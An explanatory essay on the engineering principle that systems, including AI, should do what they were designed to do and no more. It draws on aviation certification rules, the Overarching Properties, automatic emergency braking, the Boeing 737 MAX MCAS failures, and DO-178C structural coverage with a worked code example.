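# Design ethics for engineers: building AI systems that do what they were designed to do and no more

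## The principle and where it comes from

The American electrical engineer Robert J. Marks uses the term "design ethics" for the duty of engineers who build an artificial intelligence (AI) system to ensure that it "does what it was designed to do and no more". He described this duty in a 2022 interview with Gretchen Huizinga of the Beatrice Institute, a Christian think tank. The news site Mind Matters republished the interview as *Robert J. Marks*. Marks said that meeting this standard takes testing and knowledge of the field in which the system will work. An engineer who has both can assure the customer that the system meets it. Marks contrasts design ethics with what he calls end-user ethics, which concerns how people use the finished system, such as whether a commander is justified in using an AI weapon in a particular situation.

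Two years earlier, in *AI: Design Ethics vs. End User Ethics* (2020), Marks had assigned the duty to programmers and system testers, not to the machine. His examples of failed design are the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 and a Google image-recognition system that labelled pictures of black people as gorillas. His example of sound design is the Israeli HARPY missile, which circles over a battlefield until a radar beam illuminates it, then follows the beam back and destroys the radar installation without human intervention. Its makers tested it for that task and armies have used it for more than fifteen years, so in Marks's view any remaining objection to it concerns its use.

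The background to this principle is largely military. Marks is a professor at Baylor University in Texas and directs the Walter Bradley Center, which publishes Mind Matters and belongs to the Discovery Institute, a think tank in Seattle. The Office of Naval Research and several US Army and Navy laboratories have supported his research, as have NASA, Boeing and the weapons maker Raytheon. In *The Case for Killer Robots*, Marks (2020) argues that the United States must keep developing lethal AI because its adversaries will. A principle that relieves engineers of dealing with moral objections to autonomous weapons is convenient for that argument, and a reader may fairly be wary of it. But the rule about what a product should do doesn't depend on his politics, and engineers with no stake in the weapons debate have worked under versions of it for decades.

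### Older versions of the rule

Zamira Daw of the University of Stuttgart and Michael Holloway of NASA's Langley Research Center state the older rule most compactly in *From Skepticism to Understanding* (2025). Almost all safety standards in aviation and other industries, they write, aim for a product that its makers have specified properly, that does everything in the specification, and that will "do nothing it is not supposed to do". They find the same pattern in the standards for cars, railways and medical devices. In the car industry, ISO 26262 requires makers to define safety goals and test against them, while a companion standard, SOTIF, deals with unintended behaviour in a car whose parts are all working within their design limits.

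Daw and Holloway's account deserves some skepticism, because they are defending the Overarching Properties and so have a reason to see the pattern everywhere. These are three general conditions that a working group sponsored by the US aviation regulator distilled from existing standards. The pattern also fits some of the standards only loosely. The railway standards, as Daw and Holloway describe them, require a system to stay safe under faults and misuse, which isn't quite the same as requiring it to do nothing extra. Still, the pattern clearly resembles Marks's sentence. The difference is that Marks has no counterpart to "specified properly"; he takes the design as given and asks whether the product matches it.

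The clearest precursor of the principle is in American airworthiness law. Part 25 of the federal aviation rules covers large passenger aircraft and dates to 24 December 1964, according to eCFR's *Airworthiness Standards*. Section 25.1301 requires each item of installed equipment to be of a kind and design "appropriate to its intended function". Under the older text of section 25.1309, preserved in the FAA's *Equipment systems and installations* (2022), required equipment had to perform its "intended functions under any foreseeable operating condition". This is much stricter than a promise that the equipment works, because the maker has to state what it is for and then think through the conditions in which it will have to do it.

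In August 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration revised both sections. Section 25.1301 keeps the phrase "intended function". In section 25.1309, the FAA (2024) now separates two classes of equipment:

- Equipment that the rules require, or whose improper functioning would reduce safety, must "perform as intended" under the aircraft's operating and environmental conditions.
- Everything else on board, "functioning normally or abnormally", must not adversely affect the safety of the aircraft or its occupants, or disturb the equipment in the class above.

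The FAA explained that it can now approve equipment in the lower class even if that equipment may not perform as intended. A seat-back screen, for example, may fail to play films, but it must not add to the crew's workload or interfere with the instruments. European regulators had adopted corresponding changes to the two sections in October 2003, according to the same FAA rule, as excerpted by NIST, the US standards institute. A rule for small aeroplanes, in the copy on CustomsMobile, has much the same pair of requirements.

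The revised FAA rule is less strict than Marks's sentence. It allows a film player that doesn't do what its designers intended, as long as it does no harm. It also limits extra behaviour less than "no more" would, since equipment may do other things if they don't reduce safety.

Another source of the principle is the idea of intended use in machinery safety. ISO, the international standards body, listed "Intended use of a machine" among its basic concepts in a 1992 technical report, the forerunner of its current standard, *Safety of machinery* (2010). The German occupational-safety body KAN, in *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, defines intended use as the purpose that the manufacturer indicates, and places it at the start of the risk analysis that every machine builder must carry out. Under the European machinery directive of 2006, the builder must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse,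 meaning use outside the stated purpose that a maker should expect from ordinary human behaviour. If workers will predictably reach past a guard to clear a jam, the designer has to deal with that, even if the manual forbids it. Machinery designers have therefore long had to think about users, which makes it hard to separate design cleanly from use.

The professional codes go further still. Marks quotes the code of the IEEE, the professional society of electrical engineers, which commits members "to hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". He says that some people pushed during the drafting for a clause against contributing to any technology that kills, but the society dropped the idea after engineers at defence contractors protested. Marks concludes that work on weapons for a just war complies with the code, and he may be right. But an engineer who builds a dangerous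 product exactly as ordered could pass Marks's test and still break the code, because the code creates a duty to the public, whereas the assurance in Marks's interview goes to the customer.

### The basic terms, on an automatic brake

An automatic emergency brake, for example, uses sensors to monitor the road ahead and applies the brakes if a collision is close and the driver hasn't reacted. It is safety-critical, meaning its failure can kill, injure or cause serious damage. It can fail in two directions, by missing a pedestrian or by braking hard on a motorway when the road ahead is clear and a lorry is close behind.

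The desired behaviour of an automatic emergency brake is what drivers, pedestrians, following traffic and regulators need from it. The specification is the written record of that behaviour, and the brake's intended function is the task the specification assigns to it. American regulators have written a partial specification of their own, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127. *Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024) describes the standard, which requires all new light vehicles to have emergency braking that responds to vehicles and pedestrians, plus a forward collision warning, by September 2029. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration have left carmakers unsure whether the rule will take effect and in what form.

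The standard is a good example of the principle, whatever happens to it. The regulators' text on GovInfo requires that the car make no contact with a vehicle ahead or with a pedestrian, and it has a separate requirement on false activation. These correspond closely to "what it was designed to do" and "no more". The terms are precise enough to measure. Under the definitions on eCFR, braking begins when automatic control of the brakes produces a deceleration of 0.15 g, about 1.5 metres per second squared. The regulators also define a steel trench plate, the sheet that road crews lay over a hole so that traffic can pass. Cars are supposed to drive over these plates, so a system that mistakes one for an obstacle and brakes is doing more than it was designed to do.

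Verification means checking that the system meets its specification. Validation means checking that the specification and the system meet the real need. Daw and Holloway cite the medical-device standard ISO 13485, under which manufacturers verify design outputs against design inputs and validate them against user needs. The group that developed the Overarching Properties avoided both words because readers bring their own meanings to them.

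A small calculation shows how much the two checks can differ. Suppose an engineer specifies that the car must brake fully when the time to collision, which is the distance to the obstacle divided by the closing speed, falls below one second. At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), the car would start braking 13.9 metres from a stationary obstacle. A car with speed v and deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/2a. At 8 metres per second squared, a plausible deceleration on a dry road, that distance is about 12 metres, ignoring any delay in the brakes, so the car stops a little under two metres from the obstacle.

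At 100 km/h the same rule triggers at 27.8 metres, but the car needs about 48 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at roughly 65 km/h. The program does exactly what the specification requires at both speeds, so it passes verification, but it fails validation because the people in front of the car needed it to stop.

That fault is at least easy to find, because a person wrote the one-second rule and another person can read it. The reader can find the error with a line of algebra, which also suggests making the trigger distance grow with the square of the speed.

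The rule also depends on another part of the system having already detected the pedestrian 14 metres ahead. A camera delivers only a grid of numbers, and nobody knows how to write rules that pick out from those numbers a person at dusk, in a raincoat, pushing a bicycle. So engineers collect many labelled pictures and train a neural network on them. Marks describes training as adjusting the strengths of the connections between the network's simple units until its outputs fit the examples. The result is a learned component, a part of the product whose behaviour comes from data instead of from rules that someone wrote. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, for one such component in a pedestrian emergency brake.

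David Short, a systems engineering consultant in the defence industry, told the Royal Academy of Engineering that inputs and outputs in a deterministic system have an exact and predictable relationship. With a self-learning system, he said, it can be impossible for a person watching to understand how it reached its conclusion. His labels are a little loose, because a trained network whose connections stay fixed can also return the same output every time for the same picture. But the engineer can no longer read the network's rule and see what it will do with the next picture.

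Marks gives the well-known example of a network trained to tell dogs from wolves that relied on snow in the background, because snow distinguished the wolf pictures from the dog pictures. It would have scored well on similar pictures. A pedestrian detector could have learned to rely on pavements, perhaps, or zebra crossings in the same way, and a reviewer would not be able to trace the fault to any line of code.

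### Three open questions

In one answer in the 2022 interview, Marks moves from what the AI "was designed to do" to what the customer asked for, and these can differ. In his book, he also distinguishes what programmers tell a program to do from what they want from it. He recounts that German submarines in the Second World War fired torpedoes that steered towards loud engine noise, so a torpedo could turn round and sink the submarine that had launched it. Crews began switching their engines off after firing, and engineers later kept the sensor inactive until the torpedo was far enough away. It is not obvious whether the original torpedo did what it was designed to do.

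Taken literally, Marks's phrase "and no more" is a standard no product could satisfy, because it doesn't limit which additional effects count. A brake heats its discs and wears down the tyres every time it works, and no sensible customer would call that a breach. Marks observes that a network trained only to separate friendly tanks from enemy tanks will also classify a kumquat as one or the other, an ability that nobody requested but that came with the design. The FAA uses a narrower test for non-essential equipment and looks for effects on safety.

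Marks concedes that no one can be completely certain a system does what it was designed to do and no more, and borrows two standards of proof from the courts. For a voice assistant that plays the wrong song, a "preponderance of evidence" that it works may be enough. Before riding in a self-driving car, he would want to know "beyond a reasonable doubt" that it operates as intended. He then asks how to put numbers on those phrases, and refers the reader to reliability engineering. For the emergency brake, an engineer would have to decide how many kilometres without a false stop, on which roads and in what weather, are enough to justify telling the customer that it does nothing else.

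## What "designed to do" means

In ordinary use, "designed to do" can refer to a system's instructions or to its purpose. For example, the German acoustic torpedo could turn back on the submarine that launched it. An engineer might say that it did what it was designed to do, because it steered towards loud engine noise. The crew might disagree, because nobody designs a torpedo to sink the people who launch it. Marks describes the same gap in software, where a programmer looks into a surprising result and finds that the program followed a line she wrote but didn't mean.

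"Designed to do" can refer to what people want from the product (the desired behaviour), what somebody wrote down (the specification), or what the engineers built.

When people answer a complaint by insisting that a product is working as designed, they are using "designed to do", somewhat oddly, to mean whatever the product does as built. This reading makes Marks's principle empty, because every machine does what its construction makes it do. We are judging the product, so the standard has to be either the desired behaviour or the specification.

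These two standards can lead to different conclusions about the torpedo, although the submarine sinks either way. If the specification was "steer towards the loudest engine", the torpedo met it, and the mistake lies with whoever wrote the specification. If it was "steer towards enemy ships", the torpedo violated it, and the mistake lies with whoever turned the specification into a weapon.

### Three overlapping sets

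We can treat a behaviour as a response, including waiting, to a particular situation. One example is braking fully when a car is doing 50 km/h and a pedestrian is 14 metres ahead. Three overlapping circles can then represent the behaviours people want, those in the specification and those of the built product. The circles form seven regions, and the automatic emergency brake provides a plausible example for each.

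| Wanted | Written | Built | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | At 50 km/h the car brakes in time for a pedestrian. |
| Yes | Yes | No | The specification covers pedestrians after dark, but the finished car misses them. |
| Yes | No | Yes | The car brakes for a deer, an animal the specification doesn't mention. |
| No | Yes | Yes | At 100 km/h the car waits until one second before impact, as its rule requires, and hits the pedestrian. |
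| Yes | No | No | At 100 km/h the car starts braking early enough to stop. |
| No | Yes | No | A clause copied from an older model releases the brakes after two seconds, but the programmers overlooked it. |
| No | No | Yes | The car brakes hard for a steel plate in the road. |

The two entries for 100 km/h come from a single mistake, the one-second rule, which put the wrong response in the specification in place of the right one. A tester who works only from the specification will pass this behaviour, but has a fair chance of catching the missed pedestrian after dark, because there the specification is right and the car departs from it.

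It is good luck that the car brakes for deer. Because nobody promised this or tests for it, a software update could remove it without anyone noticing, including drivers who have come to rely on it. The overlooked clause is also good luck, but more fragile, because a conscientious programmer who corrects the omission will make the car more dangerous by bringing it closer to its specification.

### The Overarching Properties

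The Overarching Properties, the three conditions that Daw and Holloway defend, are rules about how these circles should line up. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, states them as follows:

- Intent: the "defined intended behavior" must be "correct and complete with respect to the desired behavior".
- Correctness: the implementation must be "correct with respect to its defined intended behavior, under foreseeable operating conditions".
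- Innocuity: anything extra in the implementation, beyond what the defined intended behavior requires, must have "no unacceptable impact".

Most of the meaning is in the definitions. The desired behaviour consists of the needs and constraints that stakeholders express, and must include those from regulations and the safety assessment. The "defined intended behavior" is the group's name for the specification. The implementation is whatever hardware or software the maker wants approved. Foreseeable operating conditions include all known conditions inside and outside the system, including abnormal ones. An impact is unacceptable if it compromises the safety assessment, which is a systematic study of how the system could fail, how serious each failure would be, and whether the design deals with it.

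The three sets are W (wanted), S (specified) and B (built). Intent requires W and S to be the same set. The specification is incomplete if something in W is missing from S, and incorrect if something in S is not in W. Correctness requires everything in S to be in B. Innocuity allows B to contain things outside S, as long as they do no harm.

The late braking at 100 km/h, the unmentioned deer and the clause from the older model therefore count against Intent. The pedestrian missed after dark counts against Correctness. Braking for a steel plate violates Innocuity if it makes the car less safe, as it surely does with a lorry close behind. A product with all three properties does everything that people want and have written down, and anything else it does is harmless.

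Holloway points out that a product built to a mistaken specification lacks Intent but may well have Correctness. Correctness requires a product to follow its specification under foreseeable conditions, so a brake that does so only in dry weather lacks it. Developers can go wrong by dismissing conditions that seem very unlikely, or by trying to cover everything anyone could imagine. Holloway thinks history shows that the first mistake is the more dangerous one.

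The working group kept the word "requirements" out of the three statements, just as it avoided "verification" and "validation", because people skip a written definition when they believe they already know the term. "Requirement" can also mean either a need that somebody has or a numbered sentence in a document, and anyone who uses the word for both will find it hard to ask whether the sentence captures the need. A need doesn't even have to be recorded in sentences. Daw and Holloway mention a drone project that used a physical model in place of conventional requirements.

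The properties rest on two assumptions, which an applicant must state but doesn't have to justify. The first is that stakeholders "have the knowledge to express the desired behavior". The second is that the safety assessment is carried out separately, outside the properties. Holloway defends the first by pointing to aviation, where regulators have long inferred competence from a company's compliance with the rules, and this has worked. If it stops working, he writes, the group can require applicants to demonstrate that the assumption holds.

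This assumes a lot. For Holloway, stakeholders are people who have both an interest in what the product is designed to do and the authority to influence it. A pedestrian has the interest but not the authority, so she depends on regulators and safety engineers to speak for her. And since the desired behaviour is what stakeholders express, it doesn't include a need that nobody has thought of. A product could have all three properties and still kill someone because it doesn't meet such a need. Holloway reports that supporters have challenged doubters since 2016 to describe a product that has the properties and still shouldn't be approved, and that nobody has managed it. But the assumptions rule out the most obvious kind of counterexample, so the lack of one is weaker evidence than it seems.

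### MCAS

The hardest modern case is the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX. It tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilot. MCAS activated on two flights that crashed shortly after take-off, a Lion Air flight from Jakarta in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019).

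*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, is the fullest account of how the function developed. The FAA set up this panel, with members from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, to examine the aircraft's certification, not to determine the cause of the crashes. FAA (2020) is the better source on the sequence of faults in flight. It reviews Boeing's repairs and draws on the Indonesian investigators' final report and on earlier findings from Ethiopia.

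Boeing originally developed MCAS because the new model's aerodynamics put it at risk of failing the regulations on manoeuvring at high speed. Boeing had in mind the wind-up turn, a test manoeuvre in which the pilot steadily tightens a turn. Its engineers didn't regard MCAS as new, because a military tanker based on the Boeing 767 already had a function of the same name. The panel reviewed the high-speed function in normal operation and had no concerns about it.

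During flight tests the aircraft then behaved unacceptably at low speed near the stall, where the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. Boeing extended MCAS to deal with this by adding low-speed values to the table that the software looks up. The table had only high-speed values in Revision C of the software requirements, gained the low-speed ones in Revision D, and went through certification in Revision E. The safety assessment covered the requirements only up to Revision C, and Boeing saw no need to revise the assessment because it had decided that high speed was the critical case.

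But the force on a tail surface grows with the square of the airspeed, so at half the speed the function must tilt the stabiliser roughly four times as far to produce the same force. The panel's chairman, Christopher Hart, described an evolution "from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system", and asked whether poor communication was partly why people missed the consequences.

MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second. Boeing assumed that if it activated by mistake, the pilot would respond correctly within four seconds, one to notice and three to react, by which time the stabiliser would have moved 1.08 degrees. That looked manageable, but a pilot who needed eight seconds would have twice as much movement to undo. The reaction times came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which malfunction is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could find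 no studies to support them, and a NASA study of working airline pilots had found substantially longer times.

MCAS also relied on a single sensor for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The 737 MAX has two of these sensors, but the software didn't compare them, so an erroneous reading from one was enough to activate MCAS. The software also had no limit on its authority that would have contained the damage from a false reading. According to the FAA, citing the Indonesian report, a replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair, and nobody detected the fault.

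Repetition made this much worse. Pilots use the electric trim switch to move the stabiliser back. Releasing the switch reset MCAS, and if the false reading persisted, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later, so even a brief correction started the next cycle. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, d, regardless of its current position. If the pilot takes out r before releasing the switch, the stabiliser ends each cycle a further d − r out of position. Boeing had concluded that several false activations were no worse than one, which is true if r equals d every time. If the pilot takes out only half of each movement, the stabiliser is five full movements out of position after ten cycles. The crew could no longer counter the accumulated error with the elevator, the hinged surface that the control column moves.

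### Whether MCAS did what it was designed to do

MCAS apparently did what its software specification required. The FAA describes the reset and the repeated commands as features of the control law, the set of rules that turns sensor readings into stabiliser movements. Boeing fixed them by rewriting those rules. The new version compares both sensors, activates once for each high-angle event, and stops while the pilot still has enough control over the nose. Because these repairs changed what MCAS was supposed to do, the fault was probably in the specification rather than in how the software implemented it.

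The answer is less clear at the level of the whole aircraft. The software's rule is to lower the nose if the sensor shows a high angle, but the function's purpose for the aircraft concerns the actual angle. If the reading is false, the software can follow its rule while MCAS lowers the nose of an aircraft that isn't close to a stall. So even someone who sticks to the written design has to decide which document to judge the system by. Holloway expects developers who break a specification into several levels to show that each level agrees with the one above, and that check should expose mismatches like this one between "reading" and "angle".

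MCAS failed when judged against the desired behaviour. Nobody with a stake in the aircraft wanted it to push the nose down repeatedly because of one bad sensor. In the three-set picture, that behaviour was specified and built but not wanted, and the sensor comparison that people did want was never specified or built. The aircraft also had an ordinary breach of Correctness. Boeing meant every 737 MAX to display a warning when the two sensors disagreed, but the warning worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack indicator.

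If a design depends on a four-second response from the crew, that response is part of the specification of the whole aircraft, and somebody has to check that ordinary crews can provide it. Boeing could argue, with some justification, that MCAS was safe when combined with a prompt, well-trained crew, and that the crew's part failed. Every aircraft depends on its pilots for something, and the rules allowed manufacturers to count on them. But Boeing removed the description of MCAS from the draft of the crew's operating manual, so the FAA board that assesses training needs didn't fully know about the function.

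Here the assumption about stakeholders' knowledge failed in practice. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the certification documents would not have made FAA staff aware of key details of MCAS, such as its sensor inputs and the limits of its authority. Passengers rely on the regulator to express what they need, but the regulator can't ask for a second sensor if it doesn't know that a function depends on only one.

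### How often the specification is to blame

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argues in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that software-related accidents are "usually caused by flawed requirements". The requirements may rest on wrong or incomplete assumptions about how the controlled system operates or what the computer must do, or they may leave out some state of the system or its surroundings. MCAS had both kinds of flaw, since it relied on a wrong assumption about pilots and its rules made no allowance for a sensor stuck on a high reading.

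Leveson therefore concludes that making software more reliable won't make it safer when the requirements are at fault. Her main example is an analysis of how an American missile defence system might launch by accident. The analysts found so many scenarios that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component was operating exactly as intended, and the danger came from missing cases in the software and obscure timing interactions between components. However, Leveson is promoting the method used in that analysis, and her "usually" is based on expert judgement rather than a count.

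*Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical, embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) uses error counts from two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo, to study how such errors arise. According to a summary by the blogger acolyer (2017), Voyager had 87 safety-related software errors and Galileo had 122, each with potentially significant or catastrophic effects. These 209 errors remained until the late stage when engineers put the parts together and test the whole system.

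But testers caught these errors before the spacecraft went into service, so they didn't cause accidents. acolyer suggests this could count as a success for the development process. The figures are therefore evidence of what goes wrong during development, and they can't establish what causes most accidents. Errors that testing catches may well differ from those it misses, and testing is more likely to miss a mistake in the specification if the tests are based on that same specification. Holloway, who is more careful than Leveson, calls it conventional wisdom that "many (some would say, most)" errors are really requirements errors, and the evidence here comfortably supports "many".

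Engineers also cannot settle all the requirements at the start by trying harder. Lutz and Mikulski (2004) report in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that, for many complicated systems, engineers keep learning what the requirements are after the system has entered service. They draw on experience at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds spacecraft for NASA.

### The reading the principle needs

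That finding is the best argument for holding engineers only to the specification. An engineer can check a product against a specification, and a court can read it. If people keep discovering what they need from a system for years after it enters service, it seems unfair to blame its designers for not providing it at the start.

This reading may correctly describe what an engineer owes under a contract, but it gives the wrong answers as an ethical principle. MCAS would be acceptable under it, at least at the level of the software, and so would any torpedo whose instructions mentioned only noise. It also rewards carelessness, because the less a specification requires, the easier it is to build something that meets it. The aviation industry doesn't accept this reading even for technical purposes. Holloway notes that the industry counts a product as having failed when it doesn't do what people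 intended, even if the cause was a mistake in recording the intention.

So the principle's standard has to be the desired behaviour, including safety and legal constraints whether or not the customer asked for them. The complaint about fairness does justify limiting what this demands of engineers. They are responsible for looking carefully for what is needed and for correcting the specification when they learn something new, but not for needs that nobody could have discovered. They still test against the written specification from day to day, but they can't treat it as the final authority on what the product is for.

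Marks probably needs this reading too, since he asks engineers for knowledge of the field as well as testing. An engineer who only had to match a document could manage with the document and testing. Knowledge of the field lets an engineer notice that submarines are noisy, or that an airline pilot with several alarms sounding may need more than four seconds. On this reading, Boeing breached design ethics when it gave MCAS a new task at low speed without updating the safety assessment, well before either aircraft took off.

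## What "and no more" means

If a product is judged by what people need from it, then "more" is anything it does or could do that nobody needs. This includes unintended functions, which the built system has but its specification doesn't require. It also includes useless functions written into the specification, even though the engineers who built them were following instructions.

In an emergency brake, these extras have different origins, and a designer can do more about some than others. Software reused from an older model often includes functions that the new model doesn't need. She can remove these, but she then has to test the rest again. The specification may also call for something that seems pointless, such as a chime that an earlier law required. She can remove that too, but not without consulting others, because the clause may have a purpose she doesn't know about.

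Hot discs and worn tyres are side effects of braking. Better materials can limit them, but nothing will get rid of them.

A hidden function is one that somebody added without telling the people who approve the product. A programmer might add a code that triggers the brakes in the workshop, and forget to mention it. The code takes a minute to delete once found, but finding it can be very hard, especially if a supplier delivers the component without its source code.

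The last kind of extra is the capacity to be put to other uses. A camera system that recognises pedestrians so that a car can brake for them could also count people at a demonstration for the police. A designer can keep its pictures away from other systems, but she can't remove the capacity, because the braking depends on the same ability to detect people.

### A strong reading and a weak one

On a strong reading, "and no more" means that the product has no behaviour beyond its specification. On a weak reading, it may have extra behaviour as long as that behaviour causes no unacceptable harm. Innocuity, one of the Overarching Properties, is a version of the weak reading.

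The strong reading is attractive because an inspector who finds an extra function can object to it without working out how it might hurt someone. But the reading is untenable if it covers everything a product does, because products have side effects and can be put to other uses. Its defenders would have to limit it to functions that somebody programmed, and even then few products would pass.

Holloway gives two reasons why a product may contain more than its specification requires. One is reuse. A brake might need three functions from a mathematical library that has forty. If the engineers deleted the other thirty-seven, they would have a library that nobody has run, and they would lose the benefit of the original's record in other products. The other reason is what the aviation industry calls derived requirements, which come from a development decision and not from breaking down a larger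 requirement. For example, if engineers decide to store camera pictures in a buffer, they need a rule for what happens when the buffer is full, although no driver asked for one. Developers should write such rules down and pass them to the safety engineers, but they miss some.

Some software also does too much internally for anyone to specify it all. Daw, Beecher and colleagues, in *Overarching Properties as means of compliance*, discuss a drone with an on-board mathematical model of its own movement. The model calculates many intermediate values that nobody has requirements for, but its results have to stay within safe bounds. A strict inspector would have to demand a clause for each of those values or reject the drone.

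Even if a product met the strong reading, it would be hard to tell. A function with two 32-bit inputs has 2⁶⁴ possible input combinations, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Testing them all at a billion per second would take roughly 585 years.

The strong reading is also too lenient in one respect, because a manufacturer can satisfy it by writing unneeded features into the specification. The useless chime no longer counts as extra once the specification includes it.

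The weak reading is attainable, but it has significant drawbacks. Assessors can check fairly easily whether a function appears in the specification, but their judgement of whether it could do harm depends on how well they imagine the situations it might meet. They may also consider only one kind of harm. Innocuity concerns only safety, so a brake that quietly stored the number plates of passing cars could pass, unless a law or a stakeholder had put privacy into the specification. An extra function that is harmless in one product may also be dangerous in the next, because the assessment holds only for the conditions the assessors considered.

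Combining the two is probably the most defensible position. Engineers should remove any extra function they reasonably can, and rely on an argument that it is harmless only when they can't remove it or when removing it would add risk. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep the function.

### How aviation looks for unintended functions

Developers of aircraft software normally follow a standard called DO-178C, published in December 2011. The FAA circular *Airborne Software Assurance* (2013, replaced in 2017) recognised it as an acceptable way, though not the only one, to show compliance with the regulations. Much of DO-178C's method comes from its predecessor, DO-178B. In *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) explain that verification under DO-178B must ensure that software performs its intended function completely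 and correctly "while avoiding unintended function".

The first step is tracing, in which developers break high-level requirements into low-level ones detailed enough to program from, and record which requirement each piece of code serves. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, note that these links must run in both directions. Reviewers can follow them from the requirements to find any that nobody implemented, and from the code to find functions that nobody asked for.

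Engineers then write tests from the requirements. These tests are good at showing that the software does what it should, but poor at finding extra functions, because nobody writes a test for a function they don't know about. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of software that monitors a stop light. One programmer may read the red lamp directly, while another may infer that the light is red whenever green and yellow are both off. The two programs agree in ordinary use, and a tester who works only from the requirement doesn't know which one she has. But if the power fails and all three lamps go out, only the second program reports a red light.

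Developers also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code's structure the requirements-based tests exercise. Code that never runs during those tests may be there for no good reason. Chilenski and Kurtz (2007), in *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Report*, compare structural coverage with checking whether every requirement has a test, drawing the requirements and the implementation as overlapping shapes. The requirements check generally finds functions that are missing from the product but not functions that nobody specified, and structural coverage generally does the reverse.

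How much coverage developers need depends on the software's level, which reflects the worst effect its failure could have.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Statement, decision, and modified condition/decision |
| B | Hazardous | Statement and decision |
| C | Major | Statement |
| D | Minor | None |
| E | No effect on safety | None |

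Statement coverage means every statement has run at least once. Decision coverage means every true-or-false choice in the program has come out both ways. A single choice may combine several conditions, and modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) means the tests have shown each condition changing the outcome on its own. MC/DC generally requires at least n + 1 tests for a choice with n conditions.

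### A branch that no requirement explains

Suppose an emergency brake has three requirements:

- If the gap to the obstacle isn't closing, don't brake.
- If the gap is closing and is less than the stopping distance plus two metres, brake fully.
- If the gap is closing but is at least that long, don't brake.

A programmer writes the function below. It takes the gap in metres and the closing speed in metres per second, and returns the braking force as a percentage. The stopping distance assumes a stationary obstacle and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared.

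```
 1  def brake_command(gap, closing_speed, service_code):
 2      if closing_speed <= 0:
 3          return 0
 4      if service_code == 7:
 5          return 100
 6      stopping = closing_speed ** 2 / 16
 7      if gap < stopping + 2:
 8          return 100
 9      else:
10          return 0
```

A tester writes one test for each requirement, leaving the service code at its usual value of 0, and the software passes them all. With a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of zero, the function returns 0. With a gap of 12 metres and a closing speed of 14 metres per second, the stopping distance is 12.25 metres, so the function returns 100. With a gap of 40 metres at the same speed, it returns 0.

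But the tests ran only seven of the eight executable statements. Line 5 never ran, and the condition in line 4 was never true. If a fault elsewhere in the car set the service code to 7, the car would brake fully whenever it gained on the vehicle ahead, no matter how far away that vehicle was.

NASA's guidance for software projects lists four explanations for code that the tests haven't covered, and each calls for a different response:

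- A requirement is missing. Mechanics may need this function to check the brakes, in which case the team should write the requirement, assess its safety and test it.
- A test is missing. The requirement exists, but the tester overlooked it.
- The code is extraneous or dead. A programmer may have copied it from an old test rig, and the team should remove it.
- The code is deactivated. The team means it to run only in certain configurations, such as on the factory's rollers.

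Adding a fourth test with the service code set to 7, just to watch the function return 100 and report full coverage, would defeat the purpose of the exercise. Under the official guidance that Hayhurst and colleagues quote, someone must run the code and also compare its behaviour with the requirement it traces to, and here there is no such requirement.

The result also depends on how the programmer wrote the code. If she had deleted lines 4 and 5 and changed line 7 to `if gap < stopping + 2 or service_code == 7`, the same three tests would have run every statement and made every decision come out both true and false. The software would then have met the coverage rules for levels B and C with the workshop function still inside. Only MC/DC would have exposed the function, because the tests never change the outcome by changing the service code alone.

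### Dead code and deactivated code

Line 5 isn't strictly dead code, because it runs if the service code is 7. Dead code is in the product by mistake and can't run in any configuration. DO-178C introduced a wider term, extraneous code, for code that is there by mistake whether or not it can run. According to *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), a guide to the changes, developers should remove such code. They may leave it in their source files only if they show that it isn't in the executable program and have procedures to keep it out of later releases.

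The SEI, a software research institute at Carnegie Mellon University, warns in its secure-coding rules that dead code, which can never run, may indicate a logic error. The programmer may have meant it to run but made a mistake in the condition that leads to it. The SEI also cautions that removing dead code can take significant analysis, so a quick deletion just before delivery isn't necessarily safer than leaving the code in.

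Deactivated code is in the product on purpose. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, describes it as code that traces to no requirement of the current system but is intended for certain configurations. For example, one program might serve two aircraft models, with a wiring connection that selects the functions for each. Developers may keep the unused functions but must show that nothing will switch them on by accident. This applies the weak reading and adds a duty to justify each exception.

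Extras can also come from the tools. The compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, can add code that has no direct counterpart in the source. At level A, developers have to check any such code.

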